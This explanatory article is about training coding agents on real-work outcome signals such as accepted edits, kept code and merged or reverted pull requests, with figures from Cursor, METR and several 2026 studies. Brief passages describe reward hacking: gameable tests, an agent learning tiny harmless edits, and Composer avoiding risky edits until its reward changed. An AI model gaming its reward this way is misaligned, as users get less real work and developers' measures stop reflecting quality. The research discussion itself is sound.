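# Outcome signals from real work for training long-horizon AI agents

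## What an outcome signal is and how it differs from a checkable reward

An outcome signal is an observable event in real work that gives evidence of how well an AI agent did. For example, a programmer keeps or deletes the agent's edit, a reviewer approves a change or sends it back, and a customer renews a subscription or lets it lapse. Such events occur wherever people use agents, and some developers have started to train on them.

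Most training still happens in simulated environments, where a program checks each attempt and returns a score. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. They report that simulation has worked very well for code. Simulation is weakest at reproducing the user, because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Real work involves real users, but it lacks much of what makes a checkable score easy to learn from.

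### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. For a coding agent, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, and searching the codebase and the web. At each step, the model receives the task, its earlier actions and their results, and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The rule that maps this context to probabilities is the agent's policy. The model picks its action at random according to those probabilities, so two runs from the same starting point can differ from the first step.

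A trajectory is the full record of a run. A rollout is an attempt that developers make to produce training data. A task's horizon is its length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need.

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable, so nobody has to show the model the right action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts training agents with earlier reinforcement training, which treated a language model's whole answer as a single decision and scored it immediately. An agent makes many decisions in a row, sees only part of its environment (such as the files it has opened), and changes that environment as it goes. Training an agent aims to maximize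 the expected total reward over the trajectory, and in many tasks the only reward comes at the end.

### A coding task with hidden tests

Suppose a firm sells invoicing software, and invoices in two currencies show the wrong total. To turn this bug into a training task, a developer needs the three things listed in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026): the code in its original state, a description of the problem, and a program that checks the answer. The agent searches the code, edits it and submits a patch, and the checker runs tests that the agent never saw. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if the patch passes two sets of tests and 0 otherwise. The first set fails on the original code, so it catches a patch that leaves the totals wrong. The second set passes on the original code, so it catches a patch that fixes the totals but breaks the tax report.

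A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes from the result of an attempt. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that replaced the reward model, a model trained to predict people's ratings, with a checking function. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such rewards in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They checked only the final answer and its format and did not constrain the reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

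A reliable checker takes work to build. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), agents write code and operate the resulting application. The checking procedure starts from a clean copy, applies only the permitted edits, rebuilds the application and runs the tests. It rejects any change to the protected test files. Checkers also score some correct work as failure. *SWE-Master* reports that about 24% of the attempts that ended without a submission had fixed the problem, and a rule that scores only submitted patches gives all of those a zero.

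### How eight attempts become a learning signal

A reward of 1 is hard to use on its own, because the agent may have done something clever or the task may have been trivial. Training therefore usually runs the same task several times and compares the scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the standard version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the group's scores to estimate how well an attempt should go, instead of training a second model to do so as older methods did.

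Take eight attempts at the invoice bug, of which three pass. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Each success therefore gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failure gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The algorithm makes the actions in the three successful attempts more probable and those in the five failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, over many tasks, the model's answers come to resemble those marked correct. Some methods compare each attempt only with the other seven, and the original GRPO divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, here 0.484.

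| Attempts | Reward | Minus group average | Minus average of the other seven | Minus group average, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 1 | +0.625 | +0.714 | +1.29 |
| Five failures | 0 | −0.375 | −0.429 | −0.77 |

Cursor leaves out the division because it would magnify small differences in behaviour into large ones when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

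The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a group of eight attempts at a task in the email program Thunderbird, of which five succeeded and three failed. Part of the task was to hide one button. Two attempts began with the same five actions. One then switched off the entire header that held the button and scored 0, while the other unticked only the button and scored 1. The 0 became a negative advantage because other attempts at the same task had scored higher.

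The algorithm cannot directly identify the sixth action as the one that made the difference. *CUA-SWE*, for instance, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Determining which steps of a trajectory caused its outcome is called credit assignment, and group comparison handles it only by averaging. If all eight attempts share an opening move, the updates to that move cancel, and the remaining updates affect the choices where the attempts differ.

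All of this requires the attempts in a group to get different results. Wu and colleagues point out that when all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happens in about one group in forty if the agent solves the task 37.5% of the time, and in two groups in three if its success rate is 5%.

It also needs attempts that are quick and easy to repeat, which simulated environments provide. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) ran eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, using 128 isolated environments at once. In its measurements with standard containers, an attempt took four to five minutes and scoring took about fifteen seconds more.

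### The same job in deployment

When the bug is in the firm's live code, a programmer hands it to the agent once, reads the change, and moves on. Nobody restores the code seven times to find out what else the agent might have done. Much other work can't be undone at all, such as an email sent to a customer. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* ranks repeatable practice as high as checkability, and its examples include court cases and elections. Their results may take months or years, and no one can replay them a thousand times with small variations to isolate what worked.

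The main loss is the comparison between attempts at the same task. If an agent solves one task 95% of the time and another 10% of the time, then with a large group of attempts at each, a success earns an advantage of about 0.05 on the easy task and about 0.9 on the hard one. With a single attempt at each, a success on either task earns 1, so the signal reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the work.

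*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws eight attempts per task in training environments, but live use gives only one response to each prompt, so there it uses the reward itself as the advantage. A judge model reads what came after the response and assigns +1, −1 or 0. A passing test counts in the agent's favour, while a user rephrasing the same request counts against it. This worked in the paper's trials, though the users were language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher.

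A company with many customers can instead average over other people's tasks, but then the tasks differ as well as the attempts. Jackson and colleagues use billions of tokens of user interactions per training cycle and still describe the objective as noisy and in need of large batches. Simulation gives developers more control, even over luck. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) studies training runs in which tools fail at random, and compares giving each attempt its own faults with giving the whole group the same ones. Developers can't control faults this way in a live deployment.

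### Signal, result and value

After the agent finishes the invoice job, its developer sees that someone merged the change into the firm's shared code. The merge is the signal. The result is whether two-currency invoices now add up. The value is what that result is worth to the firm, perhaps in refunds it no longer has to pay.

Whether a patch is correct, whether a reviewer merges it and whether it is useful can vary independently. A hurried reviewer might merge a patch that fixes nothing, while a careful reviewer might reject a correct patch because a colleague submitted the same fix an hour earlier. A correct patch might also be merged but be of little use, because the only customer it affects, who invoices in two currencies, is about to leave.

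With hidden tests, the signal closely matches the result by design, because the tests define what counts as fixed. The result can still differ from the value of the work, since a patch can pass every test and still be hard to work with. This is presumably why Cursor's reward for Composer 2 covers succinctness and good engineering practice as well as correctness, with further rewards for coding style and communication.

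Any signal that stands in for value is a proxy, and how much weight to give it is partly a matter of judgement. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) addresses this problem for recommendations on Twitter, where a user may reply to a post out of anger. The paper treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V and each behaviour as evidence about it. The quantity to optimise is then P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user valued the post given everything they did with it. Connecting V to the data requires one "anchor", a signal whose meaning is fixed by assumption. The paper assumes that a user who clicks "See less often" does not value the post. In the resulting model, a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply is stronger evidence than a click.

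The assumption matters a lot because we can't tell what people valued from logs of their behaviour alone. For a coding agent, the anchor might be a revert (someone undoing the change) soon after the change was made, although teams sometimes revert good changes too.

### One coding job and the signals it produces

The programmer glances at the invoice fix and accepts it within seconds. The firm's tests pass after a few minutes. The next day, a colleague reads the pull request (a proposal to add the change to the shared code) and merges it. Three weeks later, a customer complains that credit notes are now wrong, and a developer traces the fault to the fix and reverts it. Most of a year after that, the firm renews its contract with the agent's vendor.

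The table lists these signals and a few others that the same job could produce. The times are illustrative, for a small change in a team that reviews promptly.

| Signal | What triggers it | Who produces it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit accepted or dismissed | The agent proposes a change in the editor | The programmer | Seconds |
| Interruption or correction | The agent takes a step the programmer dislikes | The programmer | Seconds to minutes, during the run |
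| Test results | The agent or the build server runs the tests | A program | Minutes |
| Follow-up message or rating | The programmer looks over the finished work | The programmer | Minutes to an hour |
| Pull request merged or closed | Someone proposes the change for the shared code | A reviewer | About a day |
| Revert | Someone traces a fault to the change | A developer on the team | Days to weeks |
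| Renewal or cancellation | The vendor's contract comes up | Whoever holds the budget | About a year |

Four of the five signals in the story were positive, but the negative one was probably the most informative about this piece of work. The renewal is closest to value, but it also reflects thousands of other jobs, the price and the competition, so it provides almost no information about one invoice fix. Acceptance applies specifically to this edit, but it came before anyone could know whether the edit worked. Jackson and colleagues expect some movement along this scale as agents take on longer tasks. Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. On longer jobs, they expect feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome.

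### Six properties of outcome signals

A signal is *sparse* if it carries little information for the amount of work it covers. The agent may take two hundred steps to fix the invoice bug and receive only one signal, the merge. A pass-or-fail test score is just as sparse, but a developer can compensate by having the agent attempt the task more times.

An outcome signal is *delayed* if it arrives long after the actions it concerns. This gap is called the feedback latency. If a change is reverted in the third week, the vendor may already have replaced the model that wrote it.

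A *selective* signal is available for only some runs, and those runs differ from the rest. If only annoyed programmers leave ratings, selection bias makes the agent look worse than it is.

A signal is *confounded* when some other factor influences the outcome and also influences either what the agent does or which agent gets the job. Suppose the firm gives its newest agent to its most senior programmers, whose changes reviewers tend to merge whatever tool they use. Seniority is then a confounder that makes the new agent look good.

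A *noisy* signal varies by chance across work of the same quality. For example, a tired reviewer may reject work they would have approved on another day. Noise averages out over enough jobs, but errors from selection bias and confounding remain, so collecting more data of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

Finally, a signal is *gameable* if an agent can raise it without doing better work. When an agent learns to do this in training, it is called reward hacking. Hidden tests can also be gamed, which is why *CUA-SWE* has protected files. In real work, an agent rewarded for every edit the programmer keeps could learn to make edits so small and harmless that the programmer doesn't bother to remove them.

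## Accepted and kept code edits

A programmer can accept a suggested edit with one keystroke, so acceptance is among the fastest and most plentiful outcome signals. Checking whether the edit is still in the file a few minutes later, or in the programmer's next commit (a saved snapshot of the project), takes longer but usually gives better evidence that the edit was useful. AI developers have trained models on both signals.

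### What acceptance measures

Programmers accept an edit by letting it into the file, usually by pressing the Tab key. Tools differ more in what they count as a rejection. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, because these are more likely to be signs of annoyance than continuing to type. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) also separates the suggestions that users dismiss from those they ignore. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's training method that records a rejection whenever ten seconds pass without a Tab, which penalizes the model in training even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

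Acceptance is easy to confuse with correctness, persistence and usefulness. An edit is correct if the code does what it should. It persists if it is still there after a stated time, which is 30 seconds or five minutes in Microsoft's tests. It is useful if offering it helped the programmer. The invoice bug gives some cases where an edit has some of these properties but not others.

| Case | Accepted | Correct | Persists | Useful |
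|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fix rounds wrongly, but repairing it is quicker than writing a new one | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
| The programmer presses Tab without reading, and the fix drops the tax | Yes | No | Until someone notices | No |
| The fix is right, but the programmer has decided to move the totals elsewhere | No | Yes | No | Hardly |
| A suggested comment prompts the tool to write good code, and the programmer then deletes the comment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

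Programmers often seem to accept an edit in order to fix it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged how 55 students in a first-year programming course used a completion tool on one exercise. The average student pressed Tab about 35 times, and about half of those presses led to an immediate change in the suggested line. A log of keystrokes alone doesn't distinguish these suggestions from the ones left unchanged. Counting them equally is defensible as a measure of usefulness, since fixing a line can be quicker than typing it, but a model rewarded for the keystroke learns to produce the faulty line again.

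To catch students who accepted without reading, the researchers also planted wrong suggestions, such as one that lowers a counter the student needs to raise. The share of suggestions a student accepted with Tab had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the share of planted errors they accepted (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Some correlation is expected, because a student who accepts everything accepts the planted errors too. The correlation with the number of tests the student's program passed was −0.10, so a student's accept rate barely predicted whether the finished program worked. These correlations only compare students with one another, so any one student may still have accepted better suggestions than the ones they passed over. Professionals may also read more carefully.

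Rejections are also hard to interpret. In one experiment, Microsoft kept the model fixed but stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in acceptances, so many of the earlier dismissals were probably responses to the repetition. Acceptance also depends on habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions.

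The deleted comment in the table is based on *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant. In the first of three tasks, only 38% of the suggested comments were in the final code, possibly because participants used them as instructions for the assistant and then removed them. A persistence measure would count the removed comments as failures.

Measuring how much accepted code users keep can reveal problems that acceptance rates miss. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, but *The road to better completions* explains that this risked favouring many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore added a count of the characters that users accept and then keep. In a later Microsoft test of a new model without its accompanying editor changes, accepted suggestions per user did not change significantly, but retained characters fell by 13.3% at 30 seconds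 and 11.6% at five minutes. However, this count also falls when suggestions get shorter, even if users keep every character.

Microsoft used these signals to choose between finished models, but trained the models on grades that a language model gave each edit. Cursor trains directly on the user's response.

### How Cursor trained Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, handling over 400 million requests a day. Often the next edit is impossible to guess, and the model should suggest nothing. An older way to do this is to put a filter in front of the model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot scored each situation with a small statistical model using 11 features, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe using the reward to train the model itself to hold back in *Improving Cursor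 Tab with online RL*.

Suppose a suggestion earns a reward of *a* if the user accepts it and a penalty of *b* if they don't, while showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

a·p − b·(1 − p)

Showing it pays when this is above zero. Rearranging a·p > b·(1 − p) gives p·(a + b) > b, and therefore:

p > b / (a + b)

Cursor's example uses +0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, so the threshold is 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. Adding 1 for each acceptance and subtracting 0.25 for each suggestion shown gives the same rewards, so *b* can be read as the penalty for interrupting someone. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. The reward Cursor actually used also depends on the size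 of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code.

The model never has to state a probability. It learns through a policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction

∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* now stands for the model's action (a suggestion or silence), R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking that action in that state. The gradient of log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more probable. Multiplying it by the reward makes accepted suggestions more probable and rejected ones less probable, and averaging over many requests gives the update. One response per request is enough, so Cursor doesn't need the groups of attempts that GRPO compares.

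The average is correct only for actions that the current model took. After each update, the existing data is off-policy because it comes from the previous model, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to users and collect new data before it can take another proper training step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per version.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they gave the model the same number of opportunities. For example, if users had been accepting 25 of every 100 suggestions and passing over 75, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and pass over 54. The gain is mostly fewer unwanted interruptions, which is what the reward was designed to produce. These figures are not evidence that the accepted code was more correct.

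RLinf's reproduction had too few live users, so a language model scored the completions instead. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which suggests that the training algorithm works but doesn't show how real programmers would have responded.

### Training on what the programmer leaves in place

Accepting or rejecting a completion rates it but doesn't show what the model should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets that missing code from what the programmer types later. When Tencent's completion tool receives a request, it records the text just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the text between these two blocks until the programmer changes either block or moves to another file. A second language model trims the resulting text to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request, and the completion model trains to reproduce that part.

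This handles edits that someone accepted intending to fix them, because the model learns from the fixed version. Some training examples have an empty target, to teach the model when not to suggest anything. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty target for every ten with code. A higher proportion of empty targets made the model suggest code too rarely.

Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team kept changing its data pipeline during that time, so the rise reflects the combined effect of its work. Among outside users, the rate was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the one trained on kept code. These acceptance rates don't establish whether the newer model's code lasted longer. Dong and colleagues also warn that kept code can be a temporary compromise. If a programmer in a hurry leaves a quick hack in place, the model will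 learn it.

### Training Composer on live use

Composer, unlike Tab, may take many steps before the user responds. Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle that turns those responses into a new version of the model:

1. The current version serves users, and code in the editor records what they do with its work.
2. Data pipelines gather these records and convert the users' behaviour into rewards.
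3. The training system calculates how to change all of the model's weights in light of the rewards, and applies the changes.
4. The updated model runs through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at something.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and the cycle begins again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, this speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. It also limits the risk that a model training on old data keeps strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping. The regression tests matter because users' reactions only cover what users asked for that day. An update could improve common requests but damage a rare skill, and the live rewards would hardly reflect the damage.

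Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small, but both are improvements and they come from different behaviour. For example, users could keep an agent's edits because they no longer check them, but that alone would not obviously reduce complaints.

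The improvement is hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues leave out most of the details a reader would need. They give no formula for the reward and no time window for persistence, so an edit might count as persisting after ten minutes or after a month. They don't explain how they recognise a dissatisfied message. They also report no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%.

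The faster responses also make the results harder to interpret, since people may complain less when they wait less. The share of edits that persist can also rise because the agent attempts fewer difficult ones. Composer once learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, until Cursor changed the reward. The test is reasonable evidence that live training can change these signals. Cursor has since trained Composer 2.5, and the figures for version 1.5 don't apply to it.

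### How much agent-written code reaches a commit

Public data on what users keep comes mainly from open-source projects. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, which records their conversations with coding agents and links them to commits. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

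To find out what happened to each line, the researchers replay the agent's edits in order and label every line as either the agent's or already there. They then compare the result with what the developer committed. From this they calculate two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present when the agent finished

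If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces 10 of them itself, and the developer commits 60, efficiency is 60/100, or 60%, and survival is 60/90, or 67%. Across the dataset, efficiency was 59.4% and survival was 65.4%. People deleted 29.8% of the agents' lines before committing, which accounted for most of the loss.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Efficiency was 65.0% in those sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both the agent and the developer contributed. They do not treat the higher figure as a sign of better work, since the agents may have understood those tasks better or the users may have checked less.

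Other results in the study fit the second explanation. A security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in shared commits and 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. Users who read the code closely would probably catch more of these flaws, although the projects may also have differed in how exposed they were to them. The way sessions are grouped also affects the comparison, because a developer who throws out half of the agent's code and writes a replacement moves the session out of the vibe-coding group. Some of the gap between 65.0% and 55.9% would therefore appear even if agents and users behaved identically in both groups.

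Users who leave all the writing to the agent still object to what it does. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns (a turn is one request and the agent's response). They pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken, at about the same rate in every mode of working. A language model did the labelling, so the exact figure is uncertain. Pushback doesn't always mean the agent did badly, since a correction may add something the user forgot to mention. Most sessions still seem to end well, as a language-model judge gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. An agent can evidently lose many of its lines and meet several objections and still produce a result the user wants.

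These numbers come from early adopters who work in public and agreed to be recorded, and about 16% of the sessions are from Entire.io's own repository. The data include no private company code, where agents might do worse on old, undocumented systems or better on tidy internal libraries. The line-by-line figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to commits.

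If a user abandons everything the agent did, the session never enters the dataset, which makes agents look more successful than they are. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of all sessions had ended this way and scored zero, the average success rating would be 58.6 instead of 73.2. Agents can also look less successful than they are when a developer deletes the agent's code but uses the same idea elsewhere. This seems rare, since 92 of 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand did not reappear in any form.

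Efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4% between the first release in April 2026 and the September version. Agents improved over those months, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. Commit is also an early point to measure persistence, because reviewers may still reject the code and developers may later remove it.

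## Merged, rejected and reverted pull requests

When an agent or a person opens a pull request, the project's maintainers see the changed lines beside the old ones, with a description and a comment thread. Most projects first run automated checks, known as continuous integration (CI), which build the software, run its tests and look for style errors. A reviewer then reads the change and approves it, asks for revisions or closes the request. Merging adds the change to the main version of the code, from which the team makes its releases. The team can later revert the change by merging another one that undoes it.

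A merge seems like a stronger signal than a kept edit, because it usually comes after the tests have run and is often decided by someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. But whether a request is merged also depends heavily on who opened it and in which project, and reviewers disagree even about good code.

### Merged human code as a reference solution

Developers already train coding models on pull requests, but mostly on ones that people wrote. In *SWE-RL* (2025), researchers at Meta gave a model a bug report with the relevant code, and compared the patch it wrote with the patch that maintainers had merged. A patch in the wrong format earned −1. Any other patch earned a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the merged version:

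R = similarity(model's patch, merged patch)

This scoring doesn't require running any code, so almost any public repository can supply examples. But a correct fix scores badly if it edits a different part of the code than the merged change did. Other training sets therefore take the tests from the merged change and run them on the model's fix. In a task like the invoice bug, the developer who made the original repair would typically have written the hidden tests.

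Both methods use a decision that maintainers have already made about a person's code. A developer can compare any number of new attempts with that decision, so GRPO's group comparisons work as usual. A developer can instead reward an agent for the verdict on its own pull request. The reviewer then judges what the agent wrote, including things tests miss, such as whether the code is readable and whether the project wanted the change. But every attempt needs a new decision from a person, and no maintainer will review eight versions of the same fix.

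### How far reviewers agree with tests and with each other

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared hidden tests with human reviewers in March 2026. It used patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs whose fixes the projects had merged. Four active maintainers of three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes.

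Averaged over the models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would have merged. Maintainers also turn down some good human work, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches pass review 34% of the time scores 50%. This adjustment shrinks the gap to 24.2 points, and about half of the patches that pass the tests would still fail review. Some of these patches left the bug in place or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

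For training, the 68% acceptance rate for human patches matters as much as the gap. Projects had already accepted all 47 of these patches, but about a third were rejected on the second review. If chance explained the whole difference, an agent that wrote equally good patches would still get a zero for about one in three. Most of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. A yes-or-no reward loses this information, since it gives the same zero to a patch that needs a better variable name and to one that doesn't work.

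The 68% isn't a pure measure of noise, though, because the maintainers were looking at old problems in old versions of the code, and their standards may have changed since. They may also have recognised some patches, which would push the figure up. With a sample of only 47, a standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. Every human patch in the sample had already been accepted once, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would accept human work that a first reviewer had rejected.

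The review also lacked the usual automated checks, which wouldn't run on the old code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests, both of which favoured the models. Each model had only one attempt, whereas in a live project a style checker would have caught some of the faults early and the agent could have corrected them. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the gap could be different for current agents, but the inconsistency among reviewers doesn't depend on the age of the models.

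### Merge rates and reasons for rejection

Researchers can study many real decisions about agents' work. AIDev, a public dataset, lists 932,791 pull requests that coding agents had opened on GitHub by August 2025, and a later snapshot has 2.7 million. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) calculated merge rates for repositories with at least 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), then examined 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers.

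| Author | Decided pull requests | Merged | Rejections without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% | 82.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% | 49.5% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% | 80.7% |
| Human developers | 6,149 | 82.6% | 62.4% |

People use the agents in different projects and for different work, so these rates don't rank the agents by skill. Even for one agent, the rate varies a lot between samples. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that maintainers had merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025, including some from less popular repositories. They had merged 91.0% of other pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. This comparison is fairer than comparing rows of the table, though developers may still have given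 Claude Code different tasks from the ones they did themselves.

Many rejections are unrelated to the code. Devin closes its own requests after seven days without activity, and inactivity accounts for about a third of the rejected Devin requests in the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read. Sometimes another developer had already solved the problem. One author closed a request, explaining that it was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

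*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that projects had rejected 46% of the bug fixes attempted by four agents. The researchers read 306 of these rejections and could find no clear reason for 151. In 76 of the other 155, the fix was no longer relevant, mostly because of inactivity or a competing fix. In 26, the agent had broken down, for example because its session had died or it had hit a usage limit. In the remaining 53, about a third of the explained rejections, the problem was the change or its failing checks.

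*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found the agents at fault more often. Of 353 rejections, it attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to the project's workflow, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. The study excluded requests without human comments and counted failing checks as a reason, which probably explains why fewer cases remained unclear. Even so, a developer who trained on every closed request as an example of bad code would often penalize an agent because a colleague had fixed the problem first or a maintainer had no time to review the request.

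Rewarding merges can also give an agent too much credit. In 15.4% of the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read, either the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback or a reviewer had added commits before merging, and the two were equally common. For Copilot, the share was 29 of 49. If a reviewer rewrites the agent's faulty tax calculation and then merges the request, a reward for the merge also reinforces whatever produced the faulty version.

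### Acceptance of performance fixes

It is hard to tell from a merge rate alone whether maintainers choose the better work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examined this using changes meant to make software faster or use less memory, because anyone can test such a change by running the old and new code. It covers 1,262 of these changes, made by six agents in 582 repositories, with data up to October 2025. Maintainers merged 57% of the 1,105 they had decided on.

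They rarely gave reasons. Of the 480 rejections, 61% had no stated reason, and 37% happened within a day without a word from any person. Reviewers asked for a measurement of the speed-up in only 3%. What did predict acceptance was the agent's record in the repository:

| Earlier pull requests by the same agent | Fixes merged |
|---|---|
| The repository had never received one | 37% |
| It had received some and merged none | 31% |
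| It had merged 1–4 | 51% |
| It had merged 5–19 | 58% |
| It had merged 20 or more | 70% |

How often a repository's maintainers had merged agents' earlier pull requests made an even larger difference. Maintainers who had merged at most 40% of them merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% for those who had merged over 90%. Qi and colleagues detected no relationship between whether a fix was merged and either the cause of the slowness or the presence of tests. Rejected fixes were slightly more likely to include a measurement, but that difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for which agent had written the fix.

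This could mean that reviewers are prejudiced, but maintainers who have merged twenty of an agent's changes also have evidence of how it performs on their code, and an agent may simply do better in some projects than in others. One pair of requests is harder to explain that way, and would have given a model trained on merge outcomes opposite labels for the same change. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed the same deletion. A colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

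The person who merges a pull request is often the one who ran the agent. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests from the user's own account, and in 81% to 95% of the merged cases that user also did the merging. In 209 of these 306 self-merges, the user merged within an hour, nearly always without writing anything. Such a merge is closer to accepting an autocomplete suggestion than to a colleague's review. One project owner took four minutes to merge a Codex fix that was supposed to store audio data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The new code never stored the decoded audio, so the program kept recomputing it.

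Self-merging also distorts comparisons between agents and people. In five busy repositories, the merge rate was 80% for developers' own pull requests and 41% for agents' pull requests, which were nearly all from Devin. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates were 35% for developers and 39% for agents.

Still, there is decent evidence that reviewers' decisions within one project partly reflect the code itself. Qi and colleagues showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes without their outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or added less machinery. However, some of these public requests may have been in the model's training data, and some merged fixes may have improved during review. Pooling decisions across projects obscures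 much of what they reveal about the code, because projects differ in how readily they accept agents' work.

### What a merge says about quality

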